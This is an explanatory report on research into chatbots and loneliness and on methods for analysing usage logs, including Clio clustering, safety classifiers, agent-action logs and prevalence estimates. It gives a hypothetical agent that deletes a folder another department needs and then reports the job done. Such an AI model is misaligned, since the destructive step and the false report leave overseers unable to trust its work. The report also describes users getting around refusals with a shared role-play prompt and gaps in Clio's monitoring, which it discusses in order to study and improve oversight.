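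Participants who began with little social life tended to report more of it at the end, while the most sociable tended to report less. Unusually high or low scores are partly due to chance and tend to move towards the average when people answer again. If the loneliest participants in a study become less lonely, that is not by itself evidence that the chatbot helped them. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

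### Heavy users in ChatGPT's records

The parallel analysis covered people who used ChatGPT of their own accord. Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people hold spoken conversations in real time. They compared a random sample of the mode's users with power users, defined as people who on at least one day were among the 1,000 who sent the most messages in this mode. Automated classifiers labelled more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement, such as seeking support or expressing affection.

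The researchers also offered both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses. The two groups' answers differed little, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group called it a friend. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the survey appeared only on the web version, although the voice mode had started out on phones.

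The conversations showed a larger difference between power users and other people than the survey did. Every classifier flagged power users' conversations more often, and some, including the one for pet names, flagged them more than twice as often. Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came mainly from the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they made up more than half of their conversations. An average across ChatGPT's users would have hidden this group almost completely.

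Most of the power users the researchers followed over time changed little or had fewer emotional conversations, but a small number had more and more. The researchers could not tell from the records whether the chatbot had encouraged this or something had happened in those users' lives.

Comparing the two studies was more informative about voice. In an early sample of ordinary use, most classifiers flagged spoken conversations 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, that pattern disappeared, and typed conversations had the most emotional content. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak, so someone with only the usage records could easily have concluded that voice makes people emotional.

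In the trial, the 10% of participants who used their accounts most were most often in the group with the engaging voice and no set topic, so this is the kind of use to watch. That condition was also the closest to a companion app.

### Chatbots as companions

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested companionship more directly by varying how strongly a chatbot acted as if it wanted to be the user's friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. At one extreme the model was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

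Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and here the difference in liking shrank while wanting grew. A one-session test would have missed the growth in wanting.

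To check these reports against behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Forty-four per cent did so, and they had reported much more sadness at parting than those who did not.

The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals are narrow enough to make even a modest average effect of warmth unlikely. These results don't show how having a chatbot compares with having none.

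An average can also hide a minority who fare worse. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimated that warm versions put one extra person in this group for every 23 who used them. They based the classification on trends in people's ratings over a month, not on a diagnosis. Each person gave so few weekly ratings that chance could easily have put some people in the wrong group.

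A chatbot can also affect how satisfied people are with their social lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to have no conversations. Those assigned to a chatbot used it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with others, though that might have changed over a longer period.

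Other trials found no effect on loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either Replika, a companion chatbot, or word games. The groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe that it had improved their relationships, but they did no better on the social health questionnaire, which is a reason for some caution about users' own accounts of a benefit. With about 78 people per group at the end, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could not rule out a small effect.

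*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) followed 296 new university students for two weeks. They texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another new student they did not know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting a student reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam improved students' mood but did no more for loneliness than the journal. Students' mood after a conversation was therefore a poor guide to whether they would be less lonely after two weeks.

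In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but this brought no lasting gain in well-being.

### Two weeks without AI

In a study that ran from May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

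The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages, including any sent from their phones. The one-day group served as the control. A control group that gave up nothing might have guessed the purpose of the study more easily or lost interest sooner.

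Loneliness fell further in the fourteen-day group than in the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). β is the difference between the two groups' average changes, in standard deviations of loneliness at the start. For example, if that standard deviation were 10 points on a questionnaire, and loneliness fell by an average of 1 point in the control group and 2 points in the fourteen-day group, β would be (−2 + 1) ÷ 10, or −0.10. The p-value means that if stopping had no effect, about 3% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large.

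This is a small effect. If the groups started out equally lonely and their scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if stopping did nothing. The estimate is imprecise, since the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3. When a true effect is much smaller than a study can reliably detect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large.

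Two weeks after people could use AI again, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This second figure is based on the 442 people who answered the later survey and was calculated differently, so it does not show that the benefit grew. It is also unclear how far people had gone back to their old habits. The fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the control group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the researchers found no significant difference in use.

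The researchers propose that AI use displaces small occasions for contact, because people who can ask an assistant no longer ask a colleague which phone to buy or a parent for a recipe. During the two weeks, people who had stopped using AI reported more interactions in person (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10), but no significant change in working time. In written answers, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, while 42.3% said their social life had changed little or not at all.

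The researchers also calculated that spending more time with others in the first week, and being more satisfied with it, could explain part of the later fall in loneliness. But they randomly assigned only the break from AI, not the socialising, so people who felt less lonely for another reason might have gone out more as a result. The time freed by giving up AI also doesn't explain the results well on its own, because the heaviest daily users benefited no more than the lightest. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking others.

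Participants reported their own loneliness and knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks. Those who had just spent two weeks without ChatGPT may have looked for a reason why it was worth it. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the control group. But if people who stopped were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they might also have reported better moods or greater general well-being, and they reported neither.

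Dropout is another concern, because by the end of the fourteen days the study had lost 26% of the control group but only 14% of the group that stopped. If contented people in the control group were more likely to drop out, those who remained would make AI look worse than it was. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured. Of those in the fourteen-day group who finished, 81% had complied fully, so the effect of stopping completely may be somewhat larger than the estimate.

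### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Length | Loneliness and social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Other forms of ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Slightly less loneliness with voice than with text, at equal time |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | A colder chatbot | 4 weeks | No difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | A neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Less satisfaction with company, same amount of it |
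| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Word games | 3 weeks | No difference |
| Li | 296 new students | A journal or a fellow student | 2 weeks | Same as the journal, worse than the student |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Less loneliness and more contact without AI |

These results conflict less than they seem to. An effect as small as the one in the deactivation experiment (0.10 standard deviations) would almost certainly have gone undetected in the Replika trial. The comparisons also differ. Spending ten minutes with Replika instead of a crossword doesn't reduce a person's social contact, but asking ChatGPT a question may replace asking a friend. A chatbot could therefore be harmful when it replaces a person even if it is harmless when it replaces a journal. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared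 people who had daily social and emotional conversations with AI for five weeks with people who used AI as usual. Since both groups had AI, that design measures the effect of a change in use.

Participants in these trials used AI for different purposes, which limits how far one trial's results apply to the others. The deactivation experiment studied people who use AI mostly for tasks, so it does not show that someone who relies on a companion chatbot for comfort would be less lonely without it. A person with nobody else to talk to could quite possibly be lonelier. In the University of British Columbia's news article on the student trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn notes that students have many chances to meet people, and suggests that companions might help more isolated groups such as elderly adults.

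Four weeks may also be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But the study did not assign anyone to use chatbots, and it measured involvement, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it could not show which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part in that survey. The study covers a more relevant period than the trials, but its evidence of cause is much weaker.

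The models differ too. Several of these trials used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since trained its models to discourage emotional reliance. But Kirk and colleagues found a trend towards warmth across 100 models from 2023 to 2025. In their trial, attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth. The typical 2025 model was already about halfway between the trial model's default behaviour and that level. A newer chatbot could therefore produce more or less attachment than an older one, depending on how its developer trained it.

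The obvious missing experiment is a months-long deactivation trial with devoted users of companion chatbots, but it would be hard to run safely. Kirk's participants had used their chatbots for only a month, and their sadness at parting rose most in the final week. Researchers who asked people to give up a chatbot they had used for several years would need to offer them support, and a way to return to it if they were in distress.

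## How records of real use are analysed

Usage monitoring analyses records of real conversations with AI, which may already be on a company's servers. These may include conversations with people who use AI to write spam or to check a prescription. Researchers can hardly take a companion chatbot away from someone who has relied on it for years, but that person's conversations may also be on record. The findings depend on which records an analyst can get, and on whether the analyst fixes the categories in advance or lets software propose them.

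### Where the records come from

| Source | Who can study it | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The company's staff, and outsiders only by arrangement | Users of rival products, often business customers, and whatever happens after the conversation |
| Public collections | Anyone | People who would not let strangers read their conversations |
| Donated histories | The researchers who collect them | People who refuse to share, and conversations they have deleted |
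| User reports | The company, or anyone if the user posts in public | Harms that users do not notice or do not report |
| Surveys | The researchers who run them | Use that people forget or hide |

Provider logs are by far the largest source, but published analyses rarely cover all the users in them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) analysed one million conversations from the free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. It excluded business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. The results would therefore not include conversations in a therapy app built on Claude.

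*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also left out business plans. It excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These choices are defensible in an economic study of ordinary use, but they would be serious gaps in a study of harm. Teenagers are among the users people worry about most, someone may delete the conversation that distressed them, and companies ban accounts for misuse.

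Researchers outside AI companies often use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its creators offered free access to the models, and users agreed to let researchers share what they wrote. Because the conversations are public, anyone can check a classification against the text. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for example, sorts WildChat's Australian conversations by a scheme modelled on earlier studies of ChatGPT. But people who seek out a free research chatbot are unusual. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and many attempts to test the models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a site where people compare models.

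With data donation, researchers get private conversations without going through the provider. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans, who had volunteered them to a data company for payment. The histories contained more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. Some people keep one chat going for weeks and use it for everything, so the researchers had to decide where one conversation ended and the next began. In long chats, they kept consecutive prompts together if they shared uncommon words, and started a new conversation when a longer prompt shared none with the one before. This produced about 395,000 conversations. A different rule would have changed that number and any percentages based on it.

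Researchers can use surveys to reach users of every provider and ask about their motives. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. A quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had first refused, often out of curiosity or for fun. A log would show the attempt but seldom the reason. However, few respondents admitted to sharing passwords, and a survey can't show how many others had forgotten doing so or kept quiet about it.

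User reports include complaints, ratings such as a thumbs down, and posts on social media. They can alert a company to a problem within hours, but they don't reliably show how common it is. A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, based on Reddit, Quora and online articles, put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues, who cite the ranking, found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of their sample of ChatGPT messages. People probably post more often about being comforted by a chatbot than about having it correct their spelling.

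### Searching without fixed categories

Anthropic built Clio to find uses and risks that nobody had thought to look for. It announced the tool in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. An invented conversation shows how it works. A man writes to Claude in Portuguese that his mother takes a blood thinner and has a sore knee, and asks whether he can give her ibuprofen. Claude warns him about bleeding and suggests that he ask a pharmacist. He asks about two other painkillers, thanks Claude and leaves.

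1. **Extracting facets.** A facet is an attribute of a conversation. A simple program counts the messages, and a language model identifies the language and summarises the request. Here it might write that the user wants to know which painkillers an elderly relative can take with a blood thinner. Its instructions tell it to omit private details.

2. **Embedding and clustering.** Another model converts the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so each summary can be treated as a point in space, with related requests close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k groups, where k is a number the analyst chooses. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. The man's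 question ends up near other questions about combining medicines, including ones in other languages.

3. **Describing the clusters.** A more capable model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description, perhaps "Check whether medicines are safe to take together". In research use, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, which is one of its protections for privacy.

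4. **Building a hierarchy.** Clio can produce thousands of clusters, so a model arranges them under broader headings. This one might go under "Explain medicines and their side effects", and that under "Provide health information".

5. **Exploring.** An analyst browses the clusters as a map or a tree and can colour them by another facet, such as language, number of messages or share of refusals. If Portuguese conversations about medicines turned out to be unusually long, the analyst might investigate whether Claude explains drug interactions less clearly in Portuguese.

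The analyst never reads the man's messages, and nobody learns which painkiller his mother took. The clusters depend on the question the model answers in the first step. If that question had been about the user's mood, the same conversation might have been grouped with others from worried relatives.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way would cost $48.81 at the prices of the time. Of that, $45 was for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to read every conversation. The estimate assumed that conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so longer records would cost more.

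### How far to trust the clusters

Clio's developers tested it on conversations whose topics they already knew. They had Claude write 19,476 of them on subjects from 20 categories, spread evenly across 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each group to the category that fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The developers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects and part to overlapping categories.

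Conversations that a model writes to fit a category are probably tidier than real ones, but staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. In a further check of real clusters, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in the cluster Clio had assigned them to.

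The accuracy figures for clusters all concern the topic of a conversation. Someone looking for harm usually wants to know how the model behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the published figures do not cover such judgements. Claude will find a problem if the question assumes there is one. For example, if asked what the assistant did wrong in the conversation about ibuprofen, Claude might answer that the assistant never asked about the mother's kidneys, which would place a reasonable exchange in a cluster about incomplete medical advice. The remedy is to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to run the question only on conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged.

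Clio's instructions slightly favour cluster titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so that vague wording does not hide real harms. As a result, Clio can label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Clustering is also partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

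Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the University of Oxford's group because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

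METR used Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken someone without AI. It compared these estimates with completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that they correlated. A researcher studying whether users are becoming emotionally dependent has no such record to compare with, and would need to question some of the users directly.

### Counting with fixed categories

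Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. Chatterji and colleagues ran the best-known study that uses fixed categories. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. Software removed personal information, and the language model GPT-5-mini assigned each message to one of 24 topics, which the researchers combined into seven groups.

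The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a message can be meaningless on its own. In the researchers' example, a user writes only "10 more", and the earlier messages show that the user wants more ideas for cultural activities with teenagers.

Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing together accounted for about 77% of the messages. Among the narrower topics, tutoring or teaching made up 10.2%, computer programming 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. People were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, so even 1.9% is about 50 million a day. But a conversation's topic doesn't show whether it did harm. Someone can benefit from discussing a break-up with ChatGPT, and someone who depends on it heavily may talk to it mostly about football.

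Fixed categories allow comparisons over time. The same classifier, applied throughout, showed that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. If the clusters were regenerated each month, an analyst could not easily tell whether usage had changed or the software had grouped it differently. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, even when the categories look alike. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% share for programming with a 33% share in work-related conversations with Claude. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the products' users and partly to the Claude study's focus on occupational tasks.

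A fixed list of categories can hide important differences between uses. A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It notes that OpenAI's category for seeking information can include interpreting one's symptoms, checking a legal point and reading about celebrities. Only the first is relevant to a study of health harms. The researchers used OpenAI's categories to compare their results with the global figures, and also ran open-ended clustering to find topics that the categories concealed.

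Classifiers also need to be checked against human judgement. Chatterji and colleagues did not allow themselves to read ChatGPT users' messages, so they used WildChat conversations for this check. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on the study's methods, they used only 149 conversations, and the human raters often disagreed with one another. That may be enough to establish that people use ChatGPT more for writing than for programming, but it is much less reassuring for a category that makes up a fraction of a percent of messages, where a few mistakes per hundred messages could outnumber the real cases.

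### Monitoring for abuse and surprises

Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large cluster in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role play. In a third, staff found accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude.

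Clio grouped these attempts by meaning. A simple search for repeated text would have missed several of them because the wording or format varied. For this kind of work, Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections it uses in research. Clio keeps small clusters, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. Staff do not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, since it may include an innocent user by mistake.

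Clio can also help a company monitor a new product. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could control a computer's desktop. It had tested the model for risks before the release but expected to have missed some. After the launch, it used Claude to find conversations that involved this feature, ran Clio on a large sample of them, and used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against accounts that broke its rules. Tamkin and colleagues say little about what Anthropic found, so it is hard to judge how much the monitoring added to the tests.

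For the 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff spent several months running Clio on conversations about American politics and voting, and reviewed the resulting clusters for signs of deception or interference. Much of the use was harmless, such as explaining how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also forbid. These findings don't rule out the use of Claude for a sophisticated disinformation campaign. Clio looks for patterns shared by many conversations, and its developers acknowledge that it would miss a single case of extreme misuse, or a plan split between several companies' models.

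Monitoring can also reveal mistakes in a company's safety classifiers, the models that flag conversations for blocking or review. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked at the clusters where they differed.

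The classifiers flagged too many conversations in clusters where people wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because the personal details in CVs make these requests resemble attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security, as well as combat statistics for monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged too few requests to translate sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid in any language. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes.

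A conversation that a classifier misses may not have caused harm, because Claude may have refused the request. A more basic limitation is that the method treats Claude's ratings as correct when checking the classifiers. Human reviewers largely agreed with Claude's ratings on 200 conversations (correlation 0.84), but if Claude and the classifiers both missed a type of harm, a cluster of conversations involving it would look normal.

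### When the record is of actions

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, editing files or sending messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a company's shared drive. The agent takes 600 actions, one of which deletes a folder that another department needs, and reports that the job is done. An analyst would have to examine the log of actions to find the harm, because a summary of the conversation would describe only the request and a successful result.

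*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explains that agent logs record intermediate decisions, tool use and system states. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that without these logs, evaluators can learn what an agent achieved but not how or why. Analysts also have to choose a new unit of analysis. A single action is easy to classify but means little out of context, while a whole session may contain hundreds of harmless actions and one disastrous one.

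Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed both tool calls (single uses of a tool) and whole sessions because neither was enough alone. Its sample of 998,481 tool calls came from thousands of API customers with many kinds of agents, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same job. It could follow sessions from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but nearly all of that work is software engineering.

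Claude rated each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most were low-risk. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of the riskiest clusters, including one about stealing access keys through hidden backdoors, were probably safety tests rather than real attacks. Anthropic could not tell from the calls whether a trade that Claude ordered took place.

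The low figure for irreversible actions also depends on counting individual actions rather than whole jobs. If one agent makes 99 easily undone edits to a program and another sends a single email, only 1% of their actions are irreversible, but half of the jobs have an irreversible outcome. Anthropic notes that its sample gives extra weight to agents that take many steps, and software engineering, where such agents are common, made up nearly half of the calls.

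Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, before shortening somewhat. An average would have hidden this more important change. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that people were using Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

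The logs also show how people supervise the agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking every step and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible, but logs don't record attention, so they cannot show whether users were watching when they didn't interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

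OpenAI's records show how much the choice of unit can affect the results. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, using a delegated piece of work as the unit of analysis. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, so a safety team that sampled these users at random would see hardly any agent use. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of the text and code that OpenAI's models generated for users on personal plans across Codex and ChatGPT. Among users on business plans, whom the earlier ChatGPT study left out, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output.

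More than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of personal Codex users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A classifier estimated those hours, and harder tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. Still, someone who delegates a day's work to each of three agents can't review every action, so a harm may go unreported because nobody saw it. Monitoring of agents also needs to cover products that aren't sold as agents, since ChatGPT used at least one external tool in 21.9% of its turns.

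Outsiders have found partial substitutes for company logs. *How are AI agents used* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents to use. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the share of downloads that were for tools that change something, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads show what agents are equipped to do, but a developer may download a tool and never use it.

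*AgentLogs* (2026) collected logs of coding agents' actions that are public on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The collection covers about 50 times as many projects as SWE-chat, an earlier set of logs from 707 projects. Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million agent conversations but published only totals, so nobody outside the company can search the conversations for harms the researchers did not count. Outsiders can search the GitHub logs, but these come from developers who work in public. Logs of agents that handle a hospital's records or a firm's payroll stay with the organisation that runs the agent and the company that supplies the model.

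## Estimating how common a harm is among users

The prevalence of a harm is the share of messages, conversations or users that involve it. To estimate it, analysts run a classifier over a large sample of records and count what it flags. They then have to correct the count, because every classifier misses some real cases and flags some harmless ones. When a harm is rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

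### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations show a user losing touch with reality, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, it would on average produce these results:

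| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.19% of conversations, nearly twice the true rate, and only 47% of its flags are correct. Computer scientists call the 47% figure precision, and they call sensitivity recall.

Analysts who know both error rates can work back to the truth:

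true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.1%. Roughly, the numerator removes the false alarms and the denominator corrects for the missed cases.

The estimate depends on accurate error rates for the classifier. If the specificity is really 99.8%, the classifier flags about 2,898 conversations. Analysts who assume 99.9% will then estimate a rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate of 0.1%, because of an error of a tenth of a percentage point. A mistake about sensitivity has less effect. If the classifier really catches 80% of cases instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate is 0.09%.

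Measuring specificity this precisely requires reading many conversations. In 1,000 harmless conversations, a classifier with 99.9% specificity makes one false alarm on average and a classifier with 99.8% makes two, so chance could easily hide the difference. Reviewers would need to read about 10,000 harmless conversations to tell the two apart with any confidence. The conversations would also need to come from real traffic, since a classifier that does well on clear-cut test examples may wrongly flag song lyrics, crime novels and a nurse's questions about overdoses.

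Alternatively, reviewers can read a sample of the flagged conversations. If they uphold 47% of the flags, the company can estimate that flagged real cases make up 0.09% of all conversations, without knowing the classifier's specificity. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out the cases the classifier missed. In the example, the classifier missed 100 cases among almost a million unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 10,000 of those conversations to find one.

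### Messages, conversations and users

The unit of counting can change a prevalence figure more than the classifier does. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a week, with ten messages in each. Five of them each mention suicide in four messages of a single conversation. The prevalence that week is 0.02% of messages, 0.05% of conversations and 0.5% of users.

The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If those five people mention suicide every week, the yearly figure is still 0.5% of users, but if five new people do so each week, it is 260 people, or 26%. Analysts can tell which is happening only by following accounts over time, which they cannot do with a sample of unconnected conversations.

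False alarms also build up when analysts count users instead of messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a person sends 25 messages a week, roughly the ChatGPT average in mid-2025. If the errors are independent, that person has a 0.25% chance of being falsely flagged in a given week and a 12% chance over a year. Someone who sends ten times as many messages is far more likely to be counted as distressed, even if they are well. A company can reduce these errors by requiring several flags or a second check before it counts a user, but it will miss people who disclose something only once.

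### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of three kinds of distress while using ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into head counts using the company's figure of 800 million weekly users:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
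| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the head counts in the three rows overlap and should not be added together. The two percentages for suicide also measure slightly different things. OpenAI counted users only if their conversations had explicit signs of possible planning or intent, but its count of messages also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For emotional reliance, it looked for signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

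These are weekly figures. If the same people used ChatGPT every week, a weekly rate of 0.15% could mean a yearly rate anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users were counted each week, to 7.8%, if no user was counted in more than one week.

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it didn't publish its system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for these errors. If the system wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users, it would produce the entire psychosis figure even if there were no real cases. The true number could also be higher, if the system missed more people than it wrongly flagged. The figures are therefore weak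 evidence of how many users are ill, though they are good evidence that OpenAI's systems flag a very large number of people.

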